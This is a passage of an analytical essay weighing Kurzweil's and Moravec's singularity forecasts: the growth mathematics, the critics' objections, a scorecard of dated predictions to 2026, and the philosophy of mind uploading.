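The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over some four decades is about 7 per cent a year, while a doubling every two years is about 35 per cent a year, both compounded continuously. Setting *g* to 0.07 and *g*/(1 − *p*) to 0.35 gives a *p* of 0.8. On these figures, chip research had diminishing returns all along, and the industry sustained exponential growth by hiring more researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow. If computers did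 the research themselves, effort would rise along with *W* and the exponent could climb above 1, which is the mathematical form of Good's intelligence explosion.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science as a whole advances only linearly, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and they all build on earlier results. He rejected patent counts as counterevidence because they measure how many people work in a field. Whether he and Kurzweil disagree depends on the unit of progress. The same history is exponential when measured in calculations per dollar and linear when each doubling counts as one step. Kurzweil's best-known figure depends on a unit of scientific progress, but there is no agreed one.

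### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If he credits each decade with the rate it reaches at its end, the first decade counts double, the second fourfold, and so on:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

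But the rate reaches those values only at the end of each decade. If it doubles smoothly, the total is the area under the curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Crediting each decade with its closing rate also reproduces other figures in Kurzweil's book. The twentieth century comes to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the first 25 years of this century bring 100 years of progress at that rate. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the twentieth century comes to 14 years, and the 100 years of progress take 30 years to achieve. The difference hardly matters to his argument, because ten doublings give this century 1,024 times the progress of the last one either way.

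The argument's weak point is the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If that had always been true, all progress before 1900 would equal about five days of progress at the rate of 2000 (14.4/1,024 of a year), which is implausibly little for a period that includes agriculture, writing, printing and the steam engine. Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time was longer in the past, since he says that the acceleration is itself accelerating. But then the ten-year doubling holds only for a short recent period, and a forecaster needs another reason to extend it over the next hundred years.

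The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, attacked a different passage. Kurzweil's book says the next 20 years' worth of progress will take 14 years, and the 20 years' worth after that will take seven. Bess thought this "quickly veers into the absurd" if taken literally. If the halving continued, the intervals 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Smooth doubling instead gives intervals of about 13, 7, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which keep shrinking but have no finite total, so progress would not become infinite at any date. Bess's objection therefore applies to the book's loose illustration but not to the law itself.

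A related objection is that no point on an exponential curve is special. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but redrawing the chart with a different vertical scale moves the knee. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the example of an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, which doubles about every 23 years without seeming strange to anyone. The writer Kevin Kelly criticized the argument from exponential growth in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinity. This is a fair reply, but it changes what he has to prove, because the point at which people can no longer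 follow events depends on people as well as on the curve.

### Lily pads and milestones

Kurzweil illustrated exponential growth with a lake whose owner thinks it safe to go on holiday because lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it. The pads then have no room to double again, which illustrates the main objection to his law, that exponential growth stops when it reaches a limit.

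Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a professional forecaster, made this objection for two decades. He had studied the acceleration of history himself and believed he was the first to discover it, but then found "a whole cult" growing around the subject, as he recalls in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. By his reckoning, the knee, where growth begins to look explosive, comes no later than about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling, so the process may then have room to grow only about eightfold.

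Kurzweil's cascade is a real answer to this, since computing did move on to a new curve four times. But four successes don't guarantee a fifth, and the double exponential reaches physical limits sooner than Kurzweil suggested. He wrote that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century. In a discussion of his book on the blog Crooked Timber, his defender Tyler Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's limit of about 10⁵⁰ calculations a second for a one-kilogram computer. Kurzweil's fitted curve, extended to 2100, gives about 10⁵⁸ for $1,000. A thousand dollars would then have to buy many millions of kilograms of computer running at Lloyd's limit. Another commenter told Emerson that anyone who admits there is a limit is "just guessing where the limit is". That overstates the uncertainty about the next few doublings, for which engineers have plans, but it is about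 right for a forecast of a hundred years.

The longer history, from the first cells to the web, depends on lists of milestones, which are poor evidence. Modis accused Kurzweil of neglecting to define his terms, check his data or estimate the uncertainties. People also remember recent events in more detail than old ones. If a historian picks one great event from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago, the gaps between events shrink tenfold each time, whatever the real pace of change was. A historian with the same habit in the year 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500. Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists by different compilers to show that he hadn't picked the events himself, but this doesn't help much if all the compilers favoured recent events in the same way.

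Even taken at face value, the milestones may support a different curve. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, describes a hyperbolic pattern in the series that Kurzweil and Modis used. A hyperbola (the bottom row of the table above) reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas Kurzweil has said that growth will stay finite.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis calculated that an exponential trend predicted "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. According to an abstract of another of his papers, the exponential trend also required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which he considered another failure. He has a point, since it is hard to name a hundred events of 2025 on a par with the transistor, but anyone who counts the smartphone or deep learning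 could dispute his claim that none of the earlier milestones arrived.

Modis's alternative is no better supported. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) listed 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dated to 2023. He assumed that all of them were equally important, which implies that a milestone added more complexity the sooner the next one followed. He then fitted a bell-shaped curve, which puts AI near the top and the next milestone around 2050, with decline to follow. He conceded that choosing milestones is subjective. A more serious problem is that he fitted the curve to the first 13 milestones and it peaks at number 13.7, so the data contain no decline. The last four gaps on his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so it is impossible to tell from such a list whether the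 slowdown is coming. His earlier logistic forecast also put the next milestone, possibly a cluster including AI, around 2033, ten years later than the date he now gives for AI.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted that hardware would keep improving but doubted that knowledge would keep up. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2011), they argued that brain science has a "complexity brake". Their central claim, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". In the model's terms, they were saying that *p* is well below 1 for neuroscience.

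AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, for which they saw no evidence. Duplicating a brain would still require understanding how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reproduces their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

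Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read his book. His main argument against Allen's complexity brake is that the brain's design can't be more complicated than the genome's instructions for growing it. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, with one sequence occurring 300,000 times. In the anniversary selection, Kurzweil put its compressed size at 23 million bytes, smaller than a word processor. He concluded that most of the variety neuroscientists see in the brain must come from repeated patterns, random wiring and learning.

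This does answer the idea that scientists must decipher every circuit separately, but it doesn't show that the job is easy. A few lines of code can produce behavior that mathematicians can't predict, and a genome works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it. The genome's size is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to understand the brain.

AI developers mostly took the third way, training large neural networks on text and other data. The resulting systems had very broad abilities, though neuroscientists were still far from understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but their "complexity brake" didn't stop AI. Kurzweil was right that the software would come, though he had called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get it. His emphasis on price-performance has held up better than his emphasis on scanning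 brains, because cheap computing made the training affordable.

### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

If accelerating returns apply to technology as a whole, they should eventually appear in economic growth. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argues that growth will accelerate if information can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labor and materials, because ever cheaper computing can then take over more of production. Otherwise, the inputs that remain scarce will limit production, and the economy will grow much as before. Most of his tests came out against acceleration. Capital's share of income was rising, as the singularity hypothesis requires, but so slowly that a singularity would still be roughly a century away.

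Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* found no acceleration in US output between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. He usually answers that statistics miss improvements in the quality of products that keep getting cheaper. They do miss some of these improvements, but this could hide an acceleration only if the amount missed were accelerating too.

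The Australian economist John Quiggin noted in *Singularity draft review* (2005) that computing and communications were advancing quickly while transport had hardly changed. His copy of Kurzweil's new book took six weeks to arrive from America, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. He thought the future depended on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is roughly the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1 per cent.

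If the elasticity is *ε*, each halving of the price multiplies total spending on computing by 2^(*ε* − 1). With an elasticity of 1.2, spending rises by 15 per cent each time and quadruples after ten halvings. Computing then comes to dominate the economy, and growth approaches the speed of Moore's law. With an elasticity of 0.8, spending falls to a quarter after ten halvings, and computing becomes nearly free and economically unimportant. Familiar steady growth requires a value very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called it a "knife-edge". He suggested that the value might stay there because, in problems like weather forecasting, steady improvements take exponentially more computation, so an exponential fall in cost yields only linear progress. If many problems are like this, Kurzweil's exponential trend and Chollet's linear one are both correct.

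Quiggin judged in 2005 that the elasticity was slightly above 1. He reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, whose subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. Six weeks later he published it again, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2026), and was more careful. He wrote that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will take over the economy. If they don't, it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but change others little, and investors will lose most of what they have put into data centers. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible.

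Aaronson, who once called the singularity far, now thinks it "has already started". In the post quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), he adds that it is very unevenly distributed. He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He and Quiggin describe much the same world but disagree about what to call it. The unevenness matters more for Kurzweil's law than the name does, because the law predicts acceleration in technology generally, and the clearest acceleration is still in work that people do on computers.

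### The purpose the law leaves open

Even if all these objections fail and price-performance follows Kurzweil's curve to the end of the century, the law would predict the machines' power and cost but not their goals. The same chips, at the same price, could run an AI that helps people or one that deceives them. Kurzweil says that evolution increases "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. In living things the purpose is survival, and in a program that evolves investment strategies it is making money. The law describes an ever better fit to a purpose that something else must set.

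In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", but he remained cheerful about it. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, liked the book but noted that it described the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defenses, and gave no comparable treatment to AI. Debates about safety still tend to turn into debates about speed. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reported in November that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco centered on whether machines would soon improve themselves explosively, and he doubted that this was the right thing to discuss. Faster progress would bring the machines sooner whether or not they are friendly. Kurzweil bases his expectation that they will be friendly on his other claims, about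 merger and about machines growing up inside human society.

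## How have Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts turned out?

Moravec and Kurzweil dated their forecasts, and many of those dates have passed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines with a brain's computing power in the 2020s. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. The Christian Science Monitor's review of that book, *'Human' machines*, gives his dates for scanning the brain. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the singularity at around 2045.

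| Kind | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Kurzweil: $1,000 buys a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Right, if graphics cards count |
| | Kurzweil: top supercomputers do 20 million billion calculations a second | 2009 | About three years late |
| | Kurzweil: $4,000 buys that same speed | 2019 | Wrong by a factor of about 300 |
| | Moravec: about $1,000 buys 100 trillion instructions a second | 2020s | Right, if graphics cards count |
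| Machine intelligence | Kurzweil: a computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | Right, a year early |
| | Kurzweil: people dictate most text to computers | 2009 | Wrong |
| | Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due; true of some kinds of work |
| Robots | Moravec: general-purpose robots with fixed programs | 2000–2010 | Wrong |
| | Moravec: robots that learn from success and failure | 2010–2020 | Only in research and narrow uses |
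| | Moravec: robots that rehearse in simulation | 2020–2030 | Developers train robots this way, but general-purpose ones are not in common use |
| | Moravec: human-level robots | 2030–2040 | Not yet due |
| | Kurzweil: reliable household robots everywhere | 2019 | Wrong |
| | Kurzweil: automated driving on nearly all roads | 2019 | Wrong; driverless taxis run in some cities |
| Brain interfaces | Kurzweil: a small share of blind people use retinal implants | 2019 | Right |
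| | Kurzweil: detailed scans of a whole human brain | 2020–2025 | Wrong |
| | Kurzweil: implants do most of some people's thinking | 2029 | Not yet due; nothing close |
| | Kurzweil: singularity, through merger with AI | 2045 | Not yet due |
| Nanotechnology | Kurzweil: self-guided microscopic machines enter commercial use | 2019 | Wrong |
| | Kurzweil: nanobots connect brains to computers | 2030s | Not yet due; no working prototype |

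### Cheap computing

Moravec changed his date several times before he got it right. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he estimated the brain's speed at a trillion operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a machine that fast in about ten years. No such effort came, and by the end of the decade he expected a supercomputer to take 20 years to reach that speed. In the mid-1980s he raised the target to 10 trillion operations a second and expected a $10,000 machine to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion, but the date hardly changed because computing was getting cheaper faster than before.

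Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Adjusted for inflation, this almost exactly matches Moravec's figure of 100 trillion for $1,000 in 1998 dollars. However, the card still needs a computer around it, and it reaches this speed only on work that splits into thousands of parallel pieces, such as neural networks, whereas Moravec was counting instructions on a general-purpose processor. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialized chips might make the hardware available sooner. In the same exchange, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued for an estimate of the brain's computing power a hundred times higher than Moravec's. By that standard, a machine that matches the brain at Moravec's price is still some years away.

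Moravec was wrong about who would build AI first. He thought it would have to wait for the $1,000 machine, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies have since spent far more than that on training a single model. This pays because they can train a model once and then run it for millions of customers. Yet Moravec described this arrangement in the same paper. He expected big computers "at the factory" to process large sets of training data, after which each customer's copy would be "born" fully educated.

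Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, and he expected a $4,000 device to match it in 2019. A blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compared this forecast with an iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations a second. An iMac was an expensive way to buy raw computing power, since a graphics card that cost about $1,200 at the time did slightly more operations a second. Adjusted for inflation, Kurzweil's $4,000 would have bought five of these cards. Together they would still have fallen short of his estimate by a factor of about 300.

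Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the growth did not speed up as Kurzweil had expected. In his 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Over 18 years, that is a doubling every 16 months, slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2001. The double exponential he fitted to his 49 machines would have given a gain of about 230,000-fold. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, still wrote of "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth", but he describes the equivalent chart in the 2024 book as "a roughly straight line", which on its logarithmic scale means ordinary exponential growth. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu (2022), a software engineer who followed the semiconductor industry's plans at the time, recalls that people in the field widely expected the faster-than-exponential growth to be temporary.

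### 86 per cent or 7 per cent?

In the 2010 review, Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in his 1999 book. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (he expected them to come true within a year or two), 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent. His friend Peter Diamandis, with whom he founded Singularity University, still uses the figure in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that an earlier Diamandis article had cited, and found an accuracy of 7 per cent.

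To keep his own judgement out of the assessment, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) split the predictions into 172 statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers he recruited himself rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a second group, from a website where volunteers earned points for good works, the figures were 30 per cent and 57 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

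In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements for 34 raters. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to judge each statement by conditions in 2019, not by the possibly temporary conditions of 2020. This time only about 24 per cent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and half were "false". The raters were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they judged false. These were about virtual reality so convincing that people could see or touch someone who wasn't there.

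Near misses explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores. Without the "essentially correct" group, he still gives himself 78 per cent, against 42 per cent from Armstrong's own volunteers. Most of the difference comes from how generously a reader interprets the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets as evidence. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted MP3 players and cameras as portable computers. For the prediction that people would have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he pointed out that a chip with several cores could count as several computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's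 Slippery Futurism* criticizes this looseness for making his forecasts hard to score.

The volunteers could also be wrong. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that some of them may not have known about devices already on sale or in military use. The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method split this into two statements, so Kurzweil could earn a point for predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional. In the 2019 exercise, the statement that raters considered most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue.

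A percentage therefore means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were or how well others would have done. Luu's comparison helps a little. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's 7 per cent is ordinary for the profession. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent, but Luu had picked him from memory as someone with a good record, which makes the contrast less impressive.

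An overall score also averages chess computers with touch-sensitive virtual reality booths. The merger argument needs the record for each kind of technology separately.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Since 1999, Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as his date for human-level AI. In a 2017 conversation, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he said that his first book had given a range from the early 2020s to the late 2030s, before he settled on 2029. He recalled that AI experts at a Stanford conference held in response to his 1999 book expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, and that a quarter of them thought it would never happen. By his account, the consensus was 50 years at a Dartmouth conference in 2006 and 20 to 30 years at a meeting in 2017. These are his recollections rather than survey results, but they show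 expert opinion moving towards his date.

Kurzweil's measure is a valid Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and can't tell which is which. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 for a bet on whether a computer would pass by 2029. The rules give each judge two hours with each candidate. Programs have already passed shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes with a person and a program. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular kind of person, for the human 73 per cent of the time. This result doesn't win Kurzweil the bet, because five minutes of small talk is much easier to fake than two hours with a suspicious expert.

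AI has gone well beyond conversation since then. The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes OpenAI's October release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which approximate answers computers can find efficiently. OpenAI also announced that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. If "human-level" means matching the best people at a demanding intellectual task, AI has passed that level in parts of mathematics, three years before Kurzweil's date.

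AI has not yet matched human professionals in ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3 per cent. That is a huge rise in 13 months, but the model still fell short of the professional standard on most projects. No system meets a stricter definition of human-level AI that includes everything a person can do with a body, and none is yet a superintelligence.

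AI's ability to do AI research matters more for the singularity than any of these tests, because Good's intelligence explosion would start that way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still led most of the work, so AI was not yet improving itself without them.

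AI costs are also falling much faster than Kurzweil's hardware curve implies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Getting 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Hardware that doubles in price-performance every 16 months would cut costs by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, so most of the fall must come from elsewhere, chiefly better software. Kurzweil charted hardware, though he said in 2017 that software was improving exponentially too.

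On this evidence, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is a good one. It may turn out to be a few years early for the full range of human work, but most of the experts he described were much further off.

### Why the robots are late

Moravec expected robots to acquire physical skills before mental ones. He told the commentators on his 1998 paper that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human cleverness is unconscious, so robots would have to develop it from the bottom up, as evolution did. He also expected intelligent robotics to become a much larger industry than the information industry of the 1990s, and to fund AI's progress as it grew.

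Moravec was right about why kitchens are hard for robots, but wrong that machines would have to master them before learning to reason. Developers trained language models on text, which is about as close to the conscious surface of thought as anyone could get, and the models learned to reason and prove theorems while robots still had trouble with kitchens.

Moravec's examples of AI improving along with hardware were chess, vision and speech, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought them limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems limited by how much a program knew. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson rightly asked Moravec why faster chips should help with those problems. Moravec answered that computing was "the pacing factor for AI", though he admitted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases.

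Moravec won that argument for language, because training on enormous amounts of text turns computing power into knowledge, but Hanson's doubt was sound for robots. Moravec had wanted 5,000 MIPS for his first generation of robots. Ordinary desktop processors passed that before 2010, but the robots didn't follow, because nobody had recordings of hand movements on the scale of the internet's text to train them on. Any forecast that infers a new physical ability directly from cheaper chips therefore deserves caution.

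### Getting into the brain

Kurzweil's modest forecasts for medical implants were accurate. He predicted that in 2019 retinal implants would have limitations and help only a small percentage of blind people, while cochlear implants would be effective and widely used.

Forecasts about the technologies needed for merger have been much less accurate. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kurzweil expected whole-brain scanning to be possible by 2020 to 2025 and people to be downloading their brains into computers by the 2030s. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain. Kurzweil's chapter on 2029 describes people whose implants perform "the vast majority" of their thinking. In 2026, brain implants restore lost abilities to some patients but do not think for them. Kurzweil did not expect nanobots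 until the 2030s, but the simpler machines he expected first, self-steering microscopic devices with their own computers, have not entered factories as he forecast for 2019.

Kurzweil was just as optimistic about the rest of biology. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years, so that people would gain life expectancy faster than they aged. Luu found that the actual annual gain had been about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for reaching that threshold to 2029.

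The forecasts about computing and AI have done better than those about entering the brain, with some exceptions. Kurzweil was wrong about dictation and the $4,000 brain, and the retinal implants count in his favour. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment saw a slightly different pattern: Kurzweil overestimated changes in both hardware and biology and did much better on software. On either view, the forecasts about the brain did poorly. One reason to expect the difference to last is that a company can copy an improved program to all its data centers in a day, whereas a surgeon has to test an improved brain implant in animals, then in a few volunteers, and then wait for the results.

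This matters because merger depends on the order of events. Kurzweil defends his near misses with a scene from his own film, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He says he would lose the bet with Kapor, but his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", since his critics had expected the test to take centuries. That is a fair reply to those critics, but a delay of a few years matters when one technology is supposed to be ready in time for another. Even on his own timetable, human-level AI comes in 2029, the nanobots in the 2030s and the full merger around 2045. If the nanobots are delayed as much as the household robots have been, machines will have been at the human level for well over a decade before anyone can merge with them.

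People could live with such a gap if AI stayed near the human level during it. In 2015 Kurzweil called the idea of superintelligence within five years a "very radical position", and superintelligence had not arrived by 2020. The idea is much less radical now that AI leads a quarter of the research at one of the companies building it. Nobody has a brain interface that could keep its user involved in that work.

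## How would people merge with machines, and would they survive it?

Moravec disliked the thought of spending a long life "staring stupidly" at superintelligent machines while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. Transplanting his brain into a robot body wouldn't make it any cleverer, so he looked for a way to move the mind out of the brain. Kurzweil preferred to begin by adding machinery to the brain. Replacing neurons one at a time and copying a whole brain at once are two other common routes in the literature.

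### The procedures

Moravec's robot surgeon operates on a conscious patient, with only the skull anesthetized.

1. The surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. They map the chemistry of the top few millimeters in three dimensions and pick up the pulses passing among the neurons.
2. Using these measurements and a general knowledge of how brains are built, the surgeon writes a program that models the layer, and runs it on a computer beside the table.
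3. The surgeon compares the program's signals with the tissue's and adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
4. The patient gets a button. While the patient presses it, electrodes override the layer and feed the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient should feel no difference.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer.

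Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out its hand, the old body dies, and the computer goes into a new one. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a version that takes about 100 neurons at a time, along with some alternatives "for the squeamish". One uses the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers between the brain's two halves, which surgeons have sometimes cut to treat epilepsy, with surprisingly little effect on daily life. Moravec proposed connecting the cut ends to a computer, which would relay signals between the halves, learn from them and begin to add its own. As the brain failed with age, the computer would take over the lost functions.

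Kurzweil's nanobots are closer to this cable than to the surgeon, since they would need no surgery and would work alongside living neurons. To create virtual reality, they would block the signals from the eyes and ears and substitute others. They would also extend thinking by connecting the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to cloud computers that would work as additional neocortex.

The philosopher David Chalmers describes how devices could replace a brain one neuron at a time in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an extract from a 2010 paper. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron and learns its behavior and connections. When the device can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes over the neuron's role, perhaps by passing the processing to a computer by radio. It then repeats the procedure on other neurons.

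Scan-and-copy uploading usually begins with a dead or dying brain. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil suggested freezing a person's brain just before death and examining it one very thin slice at a time. He also hoped that nanobots would one day scan a living brain from inside its capillaries without harming it.

| Route | What it has to measure | What it replaces | When the person could stop |
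|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surgeon | Structure, chemistry and firing of each layer | The whole brain, layer by layer, then the body | Before any layer, but the patient stays wired to the computer for the layers already gone |
| Nanobots and the cloud | Firing of the neurons near each nanobot | Nothing at first | At any time, at the cost of whatever thinking has moved to the cloud |
| Neuron by neuron | Behavior and connections of each neuron | Neurons, one at a time | Between any two neurons, but the old ones are gone |
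| Scan and copy | Every neuron, connection and transmitter level | The whole brain at once, or nothing if the scan is harmless | Only before a destructive scan |

Stopping is easiest with the nanobots, but it gets harder the more a person uses them. Kurzweil expected the machine part to eventually do most of a person's thinking, so someone who switched it off at that point would lose most of their mind.

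### Would the result be conscious?

A patient could fail to survive these procedures in two ways. The machine might talk and act like the patient but experience nothing, or it might be conscious but be somebody else.

On the first worry, philosophers divide over what consciousness depends on. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think the organization of the parts matters and the material doesn't. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, and supports it by asking what would happen during a gradual replacement. Suppose each chip does exactly what its neuron did. The patient's behavior can't change, and that includes what the patient says about being conscious. There are then three possibilities:

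- **Consciousness vanishes suddenly.** Replacing a single neuron, or some part of one, would have to take the patient from full experience to none, which is very hard to believe.
- **It fades.** Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white, or hear but not see, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.
- **It stays.** Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible.

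The weak step is the dismissal of fading. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would function perfectly. A biological theorist can reply that the words of Chalmers's patient come from circuits that work just as before, so the words would be the same whether or not the experience had gone. The argument makes fading look strange but can't rule it out, and Chalmers grants that fading remains logically possible.

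Moravec's button has the same limitation. It tests how accurate the simulation is, but can't show whether the simulation is conscious. If the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain receives the same input as before, and the patient will report no difference whether or not the simulated layer feels anything.

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that if microchips turn out to be the wrong material for consciousness, replacing parts of a brain with them would diminish or end a person's conscious life. She would be wary of even one chip. That seems too cautious for a chip that works beside healthy tissue without removing any, but about right for surgery that replaces brain tissue.

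Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once their friends and relatives have had partial uploads and are behaving normally. Kurzweil similarly expects that people will come to accept machines in general, though he calls this a "political and psychological prediction" that science could not verify. I think they are probably right about the psychology, which would make a mistake worse because nobody would notice it.

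### Would it be the same person?

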